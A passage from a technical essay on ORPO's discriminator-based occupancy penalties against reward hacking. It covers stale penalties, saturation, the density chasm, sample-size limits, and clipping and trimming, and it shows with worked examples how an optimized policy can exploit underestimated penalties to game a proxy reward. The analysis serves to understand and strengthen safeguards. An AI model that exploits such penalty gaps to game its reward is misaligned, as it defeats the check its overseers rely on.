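From the fitted ratios, ORPO's formula gives a chi-squared of 0.56 and the lower bound gives 0.33, while the true value is 0.49. So a weak discriminator can make ORPO's total penalty too high. But training responds to the penalty at each step, not to the total, so the policy still receives a bonus at the second position, where it should receive a small penalty.

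Overfitting also pushes the total upward, both for ORPO and for lower bounds. The optimizer's curse applies to the critic too, because training selects, from all the functions the network can represent, the one that best separates the two batches, and some of that separation is luck. In an extreme case, two identical policies each supply 100 observations, and all 200 are distinct. A network large enough to memorize them can drive the logistic loss almost to zero, which puts the estimated Jensen–Shannon divergence close to its maximum of 0.69, although the true value is 0. *Variational Wasserstein gradient flow* relates the size of this sampling error to how well the class of critics can fit random labels. When the same critic is evaluated on fresh samples, its lower bound is again at or below the true value on average.

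ORPO computes its penalties on the batch it has just used to train the discriminator. Memorization would therefore raise the penalty for everything the policy did in that batch, whether good or bad. This would restrain the policy poorly, but it wouldn't reward drift. The premise that errors tend to make the penalty too low therefore holds for an underpowered critic that maximizes a bound, but only sometimes for ORPO.

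### A penalty fitted to an earlier policy

The penalty can be too low even when the estimator has no error, because the estimate can be stale. ORPO's estimate describes the policy that produced the batch, and PPO then changes that policy.

The reference policy chooses each state half the time. State one has a reward of 1 and state two a reward of 0, and the KL penalty has a weight of 1. A policy that chooses state one with probability $p$ has a true score of

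$$p-\big[p\ln 2p+(1-p)\ln 2(1-p)\big].$$

The reference policy scores 0.5. The best policy has $p=e/(1+e)$, or 0.731, and scores 0.620.

Suppose training starts with a copy of the reference policy and a perfect discriminator. The density ratio is 1 in both states, so both penalties are correctly zero. If the policy then optimizes fully against the frozen discriminator (a best response), it puts all its probability on state one. Its estimated score is 1, but its true score is 1 − ln 2, or about 0.307, which is lower than the 0.5 it had before training.

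The amount by which a frozen KL penalty falls short has a simple formula. Write $\mu_{\text{old}}$ for the policy on which the discriminator was exact and $\mu_{\text{new}}$ for the policy after the update. Then

$$D_{\text{KL}}(\mu_{\text{new}}\|\mu_{\text{ref}})-\mathbb{E}_{\mu_{\text{new}}}\Big[\log\frac{\mu_{\text{old}}}{\mu_{\text{ref}}}\Big]=D_{\text{KL}}(\mu_{\text{new}}\|\mu_{\text{old}}).$$

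The left side is the true penalty minus the frozen one. The right side is never negative, so an exact but outdated KL penalty is always too low once the policy has moved, and the shortfall is the distance moved. In the example, the shortfall is ln 2, or 0.693, which is the entire true penalty. An outdated chi-squared estimate is too low if the policy continues along a straight line away from the reference, but too high if the policy moves part of the way back.

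Starting at the best policy doesn't help. With $p=0.731$, the exact penalties are 0.380 for state one and −0.620 for state two, so both states have an altered reward of 0.620. Every policy then earns the same frozen score, so nothing in the frozen reward keeps the policy where it is. *Reward is Enough for Convex MDPs* (Zahavy, Desjardins and colleagues, 2021) proves that this difficulty is general. For some objectives that are convex functions of the occupancy measure, no fixed reward has the same set of best policies. This is because a fixed reward always has a best policy that never randomizes, whereas the best policy for such an objective may have to randomize, as it does here.

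Retraining the discriminator after each best response doesn't solve the problem either. Suppose that logits can't go below −5, so that a state the policy never visits has a large but finite bonus:

| Round | Discriminator trained on | Altered reward, state one | Altered reward, state two | Policy's best response | True score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reference policy | 1 | 0 | Always state one | 0.307 |
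| 2 | Always state one | 0.307 | 5 | Always state two | −0.693 |
| 3 | Always state two | 6 | −0.693 | Always state one | 0.307 |

From here, rounds 2 and 3 repeat forever. The discriminator is exact at the start of every round, apart from the limit on its logit, but the policy never gets near 0.731. *What makes an image realistic?* (2024) attributes the instability of adversarial training in general to the same problem, that the best critic depends on the distribution it is meant to evaluate.

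One remedy is to train the discriminator on samples from all past policies. In the example, the policy then chooses state one in seven of the first ten rounds, and its average over all rounds approaches 0.731. Zahavy and colleagues prove that the average converges to the optimum for a broad class of such procedures. But the average is a mixture that picks one of the past policies at random for each run, and each of those policies still goes to an extreme. *Accelerating Frank-Wolfe via Averaging Step Directions* (2022) describes the same behavior in the Frank–Wolfe method, which repeatedly solves a linearized problem and averages the solutions. The individual solutions may keep oscillating at a fixed distance from the optimum while their average converges. ORPO trains its discriminator on the current batch only and keeps the latest policy, so a guarantee about averages doesn't apply to it.

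### What retraining corrects

The two-state example shows the effect of very large steps, and the argument against expecting exploitation is that real training takes small ones. A frozen penalty is wrong for policies far from the one its discriminator was trained for, but at that policy it gives the right direction of improvement. ORPO's altered reward has this property when the ratio is exact, because it is derived from the gradient of the true objective.

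*Properties of f-divergences and f-GAN training* shows that when a critic maximizes a lower bound on a divergence, the bound and the true divergence have the same gradient at the current policy if the critic is optimal for that policy. The bound never exceeds the true divergence and equals it at that policy, so the difference between them is at its minimum there and has zero slope. The paper concludes that many critic updates followed by a single generator update amount to slow gradient descent on the true divergence, provided the critic is flexible enough and training can find its optimum. It adds that a few critic updates per generator update also work well in practice.

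Retraining also corrects errors that the policy has exploited, because exploiting an error produces the data that corrects it. In the earlier example, the standing car's logit should be 1.61 but is only 0.4. The next batch contains five standing cars from the optimized policy for every one from the reference, so the logistic loss still has a slope at 0.4 that raises the logit. If the policy makes cars stand even more often, the slope gets steeper. A reward model trained once on human preferences and then frozen has no such mechanism, so the record of such models may not apply to discriminators.

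The way ORPO assigns penalties limits the selection effect further. It computes altered rewards only for the state-action pairs in the current batch, all of which the discriminator has just trained on with the label "optimized policy". The policy therefore can't exploit an underpenalized state until it has visited it, and by then the state is in the training data. Errors from sampling a single batch also change with the next batch, so they partly average out over many small steps, whereas the optimizer's curse assumes one large choice based on one set of errors.

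This protection is incomplete. The policy is also a neural network, so a low penalty in one state makes it more likely to take similar actions in similar states. Retraining raises the logit in one region but may lower it in another, because the network uses the same weights for every state. The policy could then move from one underpenalized region to the next before retraining corrects each one. How much it gains depends on how quickly it changes relative to the discriminator.

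### Conditions for the correction to work

In the two-state example, the largest safe step can be calculated exactly. Replace the full best response with a cautious update that maximizes the frozen score minus $1/\eta$ times the KL divergence from the current policy. A small $\eta$ means a small step. If $z$ is the logarithm of the odds of choosing state one and λ is the weight of the penalty toward the reference, each round changes $z$ to

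$$z+\eta\,(1-\lambda z).$$

The optimum is $z=1/\lambda$, and every round multiplies the distance from it by $1-\eta\lambda$. The process converges exactly when $\eta\lambda$ is between 0 and 2. With λ = 1 and η = 0.5, the probability of state one goes from 0.5 to 0.62, 0.68 and 0.71, toward a limit of 0.731. With η = 3 it goes to 0.95, then 0.05, then 0.9999. Raising λ lowers the largest η for which the process converges, so an engineer who raises the penalty weight to correct a slow drift in the policy may cause an oscillation instead.

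Game theory gives a more general version of this condition. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without Reinforcement Learning* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2023) treats imitation learning as a game between a policy and a discriminator, and describes two kinds of procedure for finding its equilibrium. In one, the discriminator gives a full best response each round while the policy learns cautiously. In the other, the roles are reversed. Learning cautiously means using a no-regret method, whose average result over many rounds approaches that of the best fixed choice in hindsight. The oscillation in the table arises because each side optimizes fully against the other's latest move and neither learns cautiously.

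ORPO appears to update its policy quite cautiously. In the traffic experiments, Laidlaw and colleagues made five passes over each batch and set a target of 0.02 for the KL divergence between the action distributions before and after an update. In the glucose simulator, the target was 0.001. However, the shortfall of a frozen penalty is a divergence between occupancy measures. This can be many times larger than the divergence between action distributions, as in the earlier example of a policy that slips into a bad state, so the shortfall may not be small even when the update is small by PPO's measure.

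Cautious policy updates help only if the discriminator is trained enough in each round. The flat loss that Liu and colleagues observed in traffic suggests that the original code didn't train it enough. The gradient argument assumes the best discriminator for the current policy, so it doesn't apply to one that has barely changed from its initialization. The discriminator also needs enough samples from both policies in the states that matter, which are hard to get once the optimized policy visits states that the reference policy rarely reaches.

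Finally, it needs enough capacity, and here retraining can't help. *Non-saturating GAN training as divergence minimization* notes that a critic of restricted form may lead training to a suboptimal fixed point, where neither network has any reason to change. The discriminator that can't tell a car standing in a queue from one standing on a clear ramp provides an example. Keep the reference policy from that example, and let standing on the clear ramp bring a proxy reward of 1 and everything else 0. The KL penalty again has a weight of 1, and for simplicity the policy can choose any distribution over the three situations:

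| | Time on the clear ramp | Estimated KL | True KL | Estimated score | True score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 0.1% | 0 | 0 | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| Best policy with a perfect discriminator | 0.27% | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.002 | 0.002 |
| Best policy with the limited discriminator | 23% | 0.07 | 1.14 | 0.16 | −0.91 |

In the last row, the policy replaces all of its standing in queues with standing on the clear ramp, because the discriminator can't tell the two apart. It then stands somewhat more often overall, which the discriminator can detect, until the penalty stops the increase. Smaller steps and more retraining lead to the same result, because the discriminator is already up to date, has unlimited data, and is as good as its class allows. A newly trained classifier of the same design would also give a divergence of 0.07, so checking for this error requires a classifier that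 can make distinctions the discriminator can't.

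## What happens when the two policies are far apart

Most of the errors described so far can occur even when the two policies are close. When they are far apart, another problem is saturation, where the estimated penalty stops rising or stops giving a useful gradient even as the optimized policy moves further away. If every state the policy visits carries the same maximum penalty, its next updates depend only on the proxy reward.

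An engineer can remove some causes of saturation by choosing a different formula for the penalty, but the causes that lie in the samples are much harder to remove.

### Ceilings in the formula

At no point can either policy be more than twice as likely as a half-and-half mixture of the two, a limit that Xu and colleagues use to keep their ratio estimates stable. This is why the Jensen–Shannon divergence can't exceed ln 2, or 0.693 nats. (A nat is the unit of a divergence computed with natural logarithms.)

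An example from Choi, Liao and Ermon (2021), in *Featurized Density Ratio Estimation*, makes it easy to see how soon a policy reaches this ceiling. Some feature $x$ of the state, such as a car's position, has a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. Its mean is $m$ under the optimized policy and $-m$ under the reference. The true log density ratio at $x$ is then $2mx$, and the KL divergence is $2m^2$:

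| $m$ | KL | Jensen–Shannon | Expected samples with $x<0$ among 40,000 from the optimized policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.337 | 6,346 |
| 2 | 8 | 0.633 | 910 |
| 3 | 18 | 0.689 | 54 |
| 4 | 32 | 0.693 | 1.3 |
| 5 | 50 | 0.693 | 0.01 |

From $m=3$ to $m=5$ the KL divergence nearly triples, while the Jensen–Shannon divergence rises by only 0.004. A policy at $m=3$ already incurs almost the maximum Jensen–Shannon penalty, so drifting further adds practically nothing to it. This happens even with a perfect discriminator. Using KL or chi-squared instead solves the problem because both are unbounded.

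The sigmoid function, which turns a logit $d$ into the probability $1/(1+e^{-d})$, has a similar effect on individual states because it flattens near 0 and 1. In *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, the policy's cost is the logarithm of this probability. With a correct discriminator, the cost is −0.18 at a density ratio of 5 and −0.02 at a ratio of 50, and it never exceeds 0. Raising the ratio from 50 to five million therefore adds only 0.02 to the cost. ORPO's KL penalty uses the logit itself, which is 3.9 at a ratio of 50 and 15.4 at a ratio of five million, but ORPO also clips its penalties to a fixed range, so they have a maximum too.

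Computing the density ratio from the probability can also cause the opposite error. *DexDICE* (2026), a method for learning from recorded demonstrations, computes each ratio by dividing the discriminator's probability by one minus that probability. In 32-bit arithmetic, the sigmoid rounds to exactly 1 once the logit passes about 17, and a program that followed the formula literally would then divide by zero. Exponentiating the logit directly avoids this.

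### When the samples no longer overlap

Using the logit helps only if the discriminator learns it correctly. For a sample from the optimized policy, the slope of the logistic loss has size $1/(1+e^{d})$, which is 0.5 at a logit of 0 and 0.007 at a logit of 5. If no nearby reference samples hold the logit down, plain gradient descent raises it roughly as the logarithm of the number of steps, so reaching 10 takes about 150 times as many steps as reaching 5. *Classification Diffusion Models* (Yadin, Elata and Michaeli, 2024) describes the same slowdown in classifiers that separate images from random noise. Such a classifier becomes very accurate without learning much about images, and then its weights practically stop changing. At that point the logit depends more on how long training lasted than on how far apart the distributions are.

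Given enough training, the error can also go the other way. In the example with the normal distributions, Choi and colleagues fit a logistic regression whose logit is a straight line in $x$. The correct slope is $2m$. If every sample from the optimized policy is positive and every reference sample is negative, a steeper line always lowers the loss, so the best slope is infinite. Only samples on the wrong side of zero keep it finite. At $m=3$, a batch of 40,000 contains about 54 of them. At $m=5$, there is a 98% chance that neither policy's batch contains any. The correct slope is 10, but a classifier stopped early might have a slope of 1, and one trained very long without regularization might have a slope of 20. Choi and colleagues show that the number of samples needed to avoid this problem grows exponentially with $m^2$.

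The estimated ratio can therefore be far too low or far too high, and the data can't show which. Estimators that don't use a classifier have the same problem. *Flow-Based Density Ratio Estimation for Intractable Distributions with Applications in Genomics* (2026) warns that log ratios take extreme positive or negative values when two distributions share little support, and recommends plotting a histogram of the log ratios under each distribution. Anyone running ORPO could do this with the two batches already in memory. A wide gap between the histograms would mean that the size of the penalty depends largely on how training happened to go.

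### The density chasm

Rhodes, Xu and Gutmann (2020), in *Telescoping Density-Ratio Estimation*, named this problem the density chasm. In their experiments, classifiers estimated density ratios well when the KL divergence was below roughly 20 nats, but were often severely inaccurate above that. They suggest that the finite number of samples is enough to cause the failure. To rule out other explanations, they used a classifier with one parameter that could represent the true ratio exactly and be fitted by grid search. It had to distinguish samples from two normal distributions, one with a standard deviation of 1 and the other of one millionth. With 10,000 samples, the best-fitting parameter was still far from the true one. Over the range they tested, the error fell only linearly as the number of samples grew exponentially.

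This happens because the logistic loss changes little once the estimate is large. At a point where the true log ratio is 20, a sample from the optimized policy has a loss of 0.000000002 if the estimate is right, 0.00005 if the estimate is 10, and 0.69 if the discriminator is untrained. An estimate of half the true value therefore already achieves almost all of the possible reduction in loss. *Estimating Implicit Expected Log Density Ratios* (2026) still gives this as the common explanation of why large ratios are hard to estimate, since it takes many samples to tell a weak estimator from a strong one.

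In practice, estimates of the divergence tend to level off as the true divergence grows. In *Estimating the Density Ratio between Distributions with High Discrepancy*, Srivastava, Han and colleagues (2023) tested a single classifier on normal distributions with 160 and 320 dimensions. For true divergences of 40, 80, 136 and 240 nats, it estimated 21, 23, 25 and 25. If such an estimate were used as a penalty, a policy could increase its divergence from the reference sixfold while the penalty rose by only about a fifth.

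A KL divergence below 20 nats isn't necessarily safe, though. In the one-parameter test of Rhodes and colleagues, the true divergence is only about 13.3 nats. The difference between the policies can also be concentrated in a few states. In the earlier example where most reference batches contain no car standing on a clear ramp, the overall divergence is only about 5 nats.

A chi-squared penalty that works near the reference policy keeps the optimized policy from getting as far away as 20 nats. If the KL divergence is 20 nats, the chi-squared divergence is at least $e^{20}-1$, or about 485 million, because the logarithm of an average is never less than the average of the logarithms. ORPO's correct penalty would then be at least 22,000λ, which is more than any realistic gain in proxy reward. A KL penalty would be only 20λ, which a gain in proxy reward could exceed much more easily.

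A large gap between the policies therefore matters mainly when it exists before the penalty starts to work. An undertrained discriminator could let a policy move far from the reference, as might have happened in the traffic runs where the discriminator's loss stayed flat. An imitation learner that starts from random behavior is far from the reference at the outset. At that distance, the penalty is flat and gives the policy no direction back toward the reference.

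### What a batch of samples can prove

McAllester and Stratos (2018), in *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information*, prove a limit that applies to every estimation method. Suppose an analyst knows the optimized policy's occupancy measure exactly, has $N$ independent samples from the reference policy, and wants a guaranteed lower bound on the KL divergence. Such a bound is a number that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, doesn't exceed the true divergence, whatever the two distributions are. Then with probability at least $1-4\delta$, that number is at most $\ln N$. For ORPO's traffic batches of 40,000 steps, $\ln N$ is 10.6 nats. Certifying a divergence of 20 nats would take about 485 million samples.

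The proof compares the real reference policy with a decoy. At each draw, the decoy imitates the optimized policy with probability $1/N$ and otherwise the reference:

$$\tilde\mu=\Big(1-\frac1N\Big)\mu_{\text{ref}}+\frac1N\,\mu_\pi.$$

The density ratio between the optimized policy and the decoy is at most $N$, so their KL divergence is at most $\ln N$. But a batch of $N$ samples from the decoy contains no imitation with probability at least 1/4, and about 37% for large $N$. Such a batch looks exactly like one from the real reference. A method that often gave estimates above $\ln N$ for the real reference would therefore also give them for the decoy, where they would be wrong. *Wasserstein Dependency Measure for Representation Learning* (2019) states the same limit for estimates made only from samples of both distributions, which are all the discriminator has.

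The same argument limits the chi-squared penalty, but much more loosely. Since the ratio to the decoy is at most $N$, the chi-squared divergence is at most $N-1$. ORPO penalizes the square root of this divergence, so with 40,000 samples its largest certifiable penalty is about 200λ, compared with 10.6λ for KL. That would outweigh most proxy gains, so the limit alone doesn't imply that a policy can escape the penalty.

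The theorem applies only to guaranteed lower bounds. The average logit that serves as ORPO's KL penalty isn't a lower bound, so it can be 20 or 50, and that value may be right. The theorem also covers only methods that must work for every pair of distributions. If an analyst knows that both distributions are normal with a standard deviation of 1, only the two means are unknown, and 100 samples from each are enough to measure a divergence of 50 nats to within about 1.4 nats. McAllester and Stratos themselves propose an estimator without guarantees, which subtracts one estimated entropy from another, and report that it gives realistic values where lower bounds fail. They also found an error in an earlier proof that neural estimates could be accurate with far fewer samples.

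Consecutive steps in a traffic simulation are strongly correlated, so 40,000 steps count as fewer than 40,000 independent samples, which lowers the effective $N$. But the reference policy never changes, so its old samples stay valid. Pooling the reference batches from all 250 iterations of a traffic run, instead of using only the latest, would give 10 million steps and raise $\ln N$ to 16.1. The discriminator would then need the correction for unequal sample sizes.

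### A faster rate that assumes the problem away

The bound of Liu and colleagues looks more hopeful. Under it, the error in the estimated ratio shrinks at least as fast as $n^{-1/4}$, with no exponential term. The two results are compatible because Liu and colleagues assume that every density ratio lies between two fixed limits, $\alpha$ and $\beta$. If $\beta$ is 50, the KL divergence can't exceed ln 50, or 3.9 nats, so the policies can't be far apart. Liu and colleagues note that clipping the ratios would enforce the assumption, but clipping would also cap the penalty.

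The exponential cost is hidden in the constant. Written out, with the terms for the network's flexibility set to their most favorable values, the bound is

$$\mathbb{E}_{\mu_{\text{ref}}}\big[|\hat L-L|\big]\;\le\;\frac{2\beta(1+\beta)}{\sqrt{\alpha}}\,\sqrt{4B}\,\Big(\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{n}\Big)^{1/4},$$

where $L$ is the true ratio, $\hat L$ the estimate, $\delta$ the allowed probability of failure and $B$ a factor that grows slowly with the limits. The constant grows at least as $\beta^2$. To keep the bound at a fixed level, $n$ must then grow at least as $\beta^8$, and allowing for a larger KL divergence means raising $\beta$ exponentially.

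If the ratios lie between 1/50 and 50, the bound on the average error for a batch of 40,000 samples at 95% confidence is about 13,000, although no error could be larger than 50. Bringing the bound below 1 would take about $10^{21}$ samples. The actual error may still be small, since a bound of this kind can be very loose, but the bound can't guarantee that for any batch an engineer could collect.

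Averaging over the reference policy's visits can also hide large errors in the estimated ratio. Suppose the reference policy visits some state once in 100,000 steps and the optimized policy visits it 1% of the time, so the true ratio of their visit rates is 1,000. If the discriminator estimates the ratio as 1, the mistake adds only 0.00001 × 999, or about 0.01, to the average error, but it makes the estimated chi-squared divergence too low by about 10. If the reference policy instead visits the state once in ten million steps and the optimized policy still visits it 1% of the time, the same estimate again adds about 0.01 to the average error, but chi-squared is too low by about 1,000. The KL divergence is less affected. It is too low by about 0.07 in the first case and 0.12 in the second.

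Liu and colleagues use the same bound to prove that their whole algorithm converges. The proof also assumes that every state-action pair the reference can reach has at least some minimum probability of being visited, and one of the proof's constants grows as the inverse square of that minimum. If the minimum is one visit in 100,000 steps, the inverse square is ten billion.

### Estimators designed for large distances

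Since more samples help so little, several groups have changed the classification problem instead. Rhodes and colleagues split one easy problem into many hard ones. Their method, telescoping, builds a chain of intermediate distributions $p_1,\dots,p_{k-1}$ between the two policies and multiplies the ratios of neighbors:

$$\frac{\mu_\pi}{\mu_{\text{ref}}}=\frac{\mu_\pi}{p_1}\cdot\frac{p_1}{p_2}\cdots\frac{p_{k-1}}{\mu_{\text{ref}}}.$$

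Rhodes and colleagues sample from the intermediate distributions without needing a formula for them. They pair a sample from one end with a sample from the other, then either blend the two or take some coordinates from each. A separate classifier learns the ratio between each pair of neighboring distributions. Because neighbors overlap heavily, no classifier can separate them easily, so each has to learn the ratio properly. In the one-parameter test, telescoping with 100 samples was more accurate than a single classifier with 100,000. On 320-dimensional normal distributions, telescoping measured divergences of up to 80 nats.

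The example with the normal distributions shows the weakness of telescoping. Let $m$ be 5, and place nine intermediate distributions one unit apart between the means of 5 and −5. At $x=5$ the ten log ratios are 0.5, 1.5, 2.5 and so on up to 9.5, and they add up to the correct 50. But the classifier that estimates the last ratio was trained on samples centered on −4 and −5, and it is now evaluated at $x=5$, where it had no training data. Rhodes and colleagues pointed out this mismatch and reported no harm from it, perhaps because their classifiers shared most of their weights.

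Srivastava and colleagues, who include all three people who wrote the telescoping paper, later found that it does cause harm. In their demonstration, every classifier in the chain was accurate on its own training distribution but inaccurate on samples from the two ends, so the product was also wrong. Yadin and colleagues add that small errors in the individual ratios accumulate. In their comparison, telescoping could model handwritten digits but failed on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small color photographs.

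Srivastava and colleagues instead propose a single classifier with more than two classes. Its classes are the two policies and one or more auxiliary distributions that overlap with both, and it learns to predict which of these each sample came from. The difference between the logits for the two policies is the log density ratio. This multinomial estimator trains on all the distributions together, so in theory it is correct wherever any of them has samples.

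Choi and colleagues used a third approach, featurized estimation. They first train an invertible network on the pooled samples, so that it maps both distributions into one compact region, and then train an ordinary classifier on the mapped samples. An invertible map leaves every density ratio unchanged, so the classifier's estimates also apply to the original samples. But for the same reason, as Srivastava and colleagues point out, the map can't bring the distributions any closer in KL divergence.

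Srivastava and colleagues compared all these methods on one-dimensional normal distributions with 100,000 samples:

| Method | Estimate when the true KL is 200 | Estimate when the true KL is 356 |
|---|---|---|
| Single classifier | 22 | 20 |
| Featurized | 15 | 14 |
| Telescoping | 136 | 208 |
| Multinomial | 203 | 360 |

When an estimate is used as a penalty, its change from one column to the next matters more than its error in either. The single classifier's estimate saturates and doesn't rise at all when the distributions move apart. The telescoping estimate is far too low in both columns, but it rises by about half as much as the true divergence. A penalty based on it would still increase as the policy drifted further, and a larger λ could make up part of the shortfall.

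The multinomial result probably overstates how accurate the method is in general. Its logits were quadratic functions of $x$, and the log ratio of two normal distributions is exactly quadratic, so the classifier could extrapolate correctly from the few places where the classes overlap. The method stayed fairly accurate when Srivastava and colleagues replaced the normal distributions with heavier-tailed ones, giving 114 for a true value of 103 in one case and 49 for 51 in another. However, they provide no bound on the error and say that the choice of auxiliary distribution strongly affects the result. Yadin and colleagues found a related failure in a neural network with many classes, which they trained to recognize how much noise an image contained. With the usual classification loss alone, its probabilities were accurate only for classes close to the correct one, so the ratio between two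 distant classes was wrong. A penalty on a distant policy requires that kind of ratio. They corrected the error by adding a loss on the network's gradient, but that loss relies on a property of added Gaussian noise that policies don't share.

Later methods replace the chain with a continuous path, which avoids comparing distant distributions directly. *One-Step Score-Based Density Ratio Estimation* (2026) notes that existing versions rely on compute-intensive numerical integration, and proposes an approximation that needs less compute. *Density Ratio Estimation with Stein Displacement Fields* (2026) notes that all the recent bridging methods still need samples from both distributions.

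Nobody seems to have published a method that uses telescoping inside policy optimization. This is less certain for multinomial estimators, but Srivastava and colleagues tested theirs only on fixed distributions. Laidlaw and colleagues use a single two-class discriminator in ORPO, and *DexDICE* trains two, each for a different ratio. One likely reason for not using telescoping is the added computation. Training a single discriminator properly doubled the length of the traffic runs, and telescoping needed up to 28 intermediate distributions in the one-dimensional comparison. The multinomial estimator needed one there and at most five in high dimensions.

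Batches from earlier versions of the policy can serve as intermediate distributions. If training started from the reference, as in traffic, these batches lead from the reference to the current policy in small steps. An engineer could keep some of them as extra classes for a multinomial discriminator without running more simulations. They would cover states between the two policies, but not the states the policy is about to enter. Because the ratio is out of date during an update, the penalty becomes the log ratio of two distributions averaged over a third. *Estimating Implicit Expected Log Density Ratios* studies this quantity and warns that, with a chain of intermediate distributions, the third distribution may lie far from the training data of some or all of the classifiers.

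## Noise in the estimated ratios

The discriminator's logits are noisy even when the two policies are close, because every batch is a different sample and the network never fits it perfectly. The harm from this noise depends on whether the penalty uses the logit or its exponential, and on whether the errors persist across updates.

### How exponentiation turns noise into bias

Suppose the error $\varepsilon$ in the logit is normal, with mean zero and standard deviation $s$. The estimated ratio is then the true ratio times $e^{\varepsilon}$, and

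$$\mathbb{E}[e^{\varepsilon}]=e^{s^2/2}.$$

On average, the estimate overstates the ratio by a factor of 1.65 when $s=1$ and 7.4 when $s=2$. An error of +2 in the log ratio multiplies the ratio by 7.4, while an error of −2 reduces it by only 86%, so overestimates outweigh underestimates in the average.

An overstated ratio sounds safe, since it makes the penalty too high. But ORPO divides its penalty by the square root of the estimated chi-squared, and the noise inflates that too. A few large overestimates therefore lower the penalty everywhere else. If chi-squared is large and the noise is equally strong in all states, the effect is as follows:

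| Standard deviation of the error | Average overstatement of the ratio | Penalty where the logit is exactly right | Visits with too low a penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.13-fold | 94% of the correct value | 55% |
| 1 | 1.65-fold | 78% | 60% |
| 2 | 7.4-fold | 37% | 69% |

The penalty is too high on average but too low on most visits.

The KL penalty uses the logit directly, so logit errors that average zero add no bias. If the ratio is right on average instead, the logit is too low by $s^2/2$ on average, which makes the KL penalty too low by $\lambda s^2/2$. However, KL penalizes rare extreme states much less than chi-squared does.

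The division causes a second problem at the start of training. When the policy is still a copy of the reference, every true ratio is 1 and the correct penalty is zero. The estimated ratios differ from 1 only by noise, and ORPO divides this noise by a number that is also noise. If the errors average zero, the resulting penalty has a standard deviation of about 1.4λ whether $s$ is 0.1 or 0.001, so a more accurate discriminator doesn't help. In the KL version the noise is λ$s$, which shrinks as the discriminator improves.

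### Averages dominated by a few samples

Even a perfect discriminator leaves noise in any average over a batch. Song and Ermon (2019), in *Understanding the Limitations of Variational Mutual Information Estimators*, prove that the average of the true ratio over $n$ independent reference samples has a variance of at least

$$\frac{e^{D_{\text{KL}}}-1}{n}.$$

The ratio's variance under the reference is the chi-squared divergence, which is at least $e^{D_{\text{KL}}}-1$. With 40,000 reference samples, the standard deviation of the average ratio is at least 0.06 when the KL divergence is 5 nats, 0.74 at 10 nats and 9 at 15 nats. Since the true average is always 1, checking whether $e^{\hat d}$ averages 1 over the reference batch is a useful test at 5 nats, but this noise makes it nearly worthless at 15.

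ORPO's estimate of chi-squared averages the ratio over the states the optimized policy visits, where extreme values matter even more. For the two normal distributions with means of 2 and −2, which are 8 nats apart, half of $\chi^2+1$ comes from states with $x$ above 6. A batch of 40,000 independent steps contains 1.3 such states on average, but 28% of batches contain none, and in those the estimate averages about half the true value. The average logit over the same kind of batch stays within a few hundredths of the correct value of 8.

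### What clipping and trimming cost

Laidlaw and colleagues clip ORPO's penalty because it sometimes blew up and caused numerical problems, especially with chi-squared. The limits, $-\delta$ and $\delta$, differ greatly among the four environments, one of which is a small grid world where a robot waters tomatoes:

| Environment | Limit δ | Standard deviation of the proxy reward | Limit in standard deviations |
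|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | 10 | 0.0002 | 50,000 |
| Pandemic | 0.1 | 0.08 | 1.25 |
| Tomato grid world | 1,000 | 0.05 | 20,000 |
| Glucose | 10 billion | 0.05 | 200 billion |

The last column assumes that the limit applies after multiplication by λ, as the wording suggests. In that case, the limits in traffic, glucose and the grid world do little except prevent numerical overflow, and only the pandemic limit is low enough to matter in ordinary training. With λ = 0.016 and a chi-squared of 1, the pandemic penalty reaches its limit at a ratio of 7.25, so a state with a ratio of seven million is penalized no more than one with a ratio of 8. If such a state brings a proxy reward 2 standard deviations above average, the policy gains 0.16 and loses at most 0.1 to the penalty. Retraining the discriminator can't correct this, because its output may already be perfectly accurate.

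If the limit applied before multiplication by λ, the largest possible penalty in the pandemic simulator would be 0.0016, or 2% of a standard deviation. That seems too small to explain how well ORPO worked there.

Without clipping, training ended in numerical errors. Raising or lowering the limit tenfold changed the true reward little, and Laidlaw and colleagues conclude that the limit doesn't need precise tuning. This is unsurprising in three of the environments, where even the lower limit would hardly ever have applied. The pandemic result is more informative because the lower limit there was only 0.01, an eighth of a standard deviation, yet the median true reward fell only from −10.68 to −10.77, well within the variation between runs. Perhaps a policy that starts at the reference begins where the penalty is still rising and seldom reaches the limit. The experiment doesn't show whether this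 happened, because it measured true reward and not how many penalties reached the limit.

The second stabilizer is a trimmed mean, which drops the highest and lowest 1% of values when estimating chi-squared. Suppose 0.5% of the optimized policy's visits have a ratio of 1,000. These visits add about 5 to chi-squared, and trimming removes all of them. If the other visits come from the two-state car in the first example, the true chi-squared is 6.75 and the trimmed estimate is 1.78.

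This error doesn't weaken the restraint, because a smaller chi-squared means a smaller divisor. The penalty in every state, including the extreme ones, is nearly twice what it should be until it reaches the clipping limit. The error is harmful when someone uses the estimate to calculate the guarantee of Laidlaw and colleagues. With a correlation of 0.8 and a proxy gain of 1.2 standard deviations, trimming alone makes the true reward appear guaranteed to rise by 0.50 standard deviations when it could fall by 0.45.

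Clipping lowers variance but adds bias in many other settings. *Bias-Variance Trade-off for Clipped Stochastic First-Order Methods* (2025) analyzes this tradeoff for gradients with noise so heavy-tailed that its mean may be infinite. Song and Ermon clip density ratios too, but only in an average that their estimator subtracts. Clipping the largest ratios there raises the estimated divergence, which would be the safer direction for a penalty. On one benchmark, their estimator had nearly a hundred times less variance than an unclipped one, with similar bias. But it still saturated when the divergence was already large, and the estimate barely rose when they doubled the true divergence by pairing two independent images.

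Another way to limit the ratio is to mix a small share $\alpha$ of the optimized policy into the reference before comparing them. The ratio then can't exceed $1/\alpha$. *Relative Density-Ratio Estimation for Robust Distribution Comparison* (2011) shows that lowering the largest ratio this way also lowers an upper bound on the variance of the estimated divergence. With $\alpha=0.01$, true ratios of 100, 1,000 and a million become about 50, 91 and 100. The penalty still flattens as the true ratio grows, but never completely.

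### A learning discriminator against a pretrained one

*Internally Rewarded Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) shows how this kind of noise affects the training of policies whose whole reward comes from a discriminator that learns alongside them. The discriminator is a classifier that predicts a label from what the policy has observed. In one task, the policy moves a 4-by-4-pixel window across a cluttered image, and after 18 moves the classifier predicts which digit the image contains. The reward is the logarithm of the probability the classifier gives to the correct digit, minus the logarithm of 0.1, the probability of guessing correctly at random.

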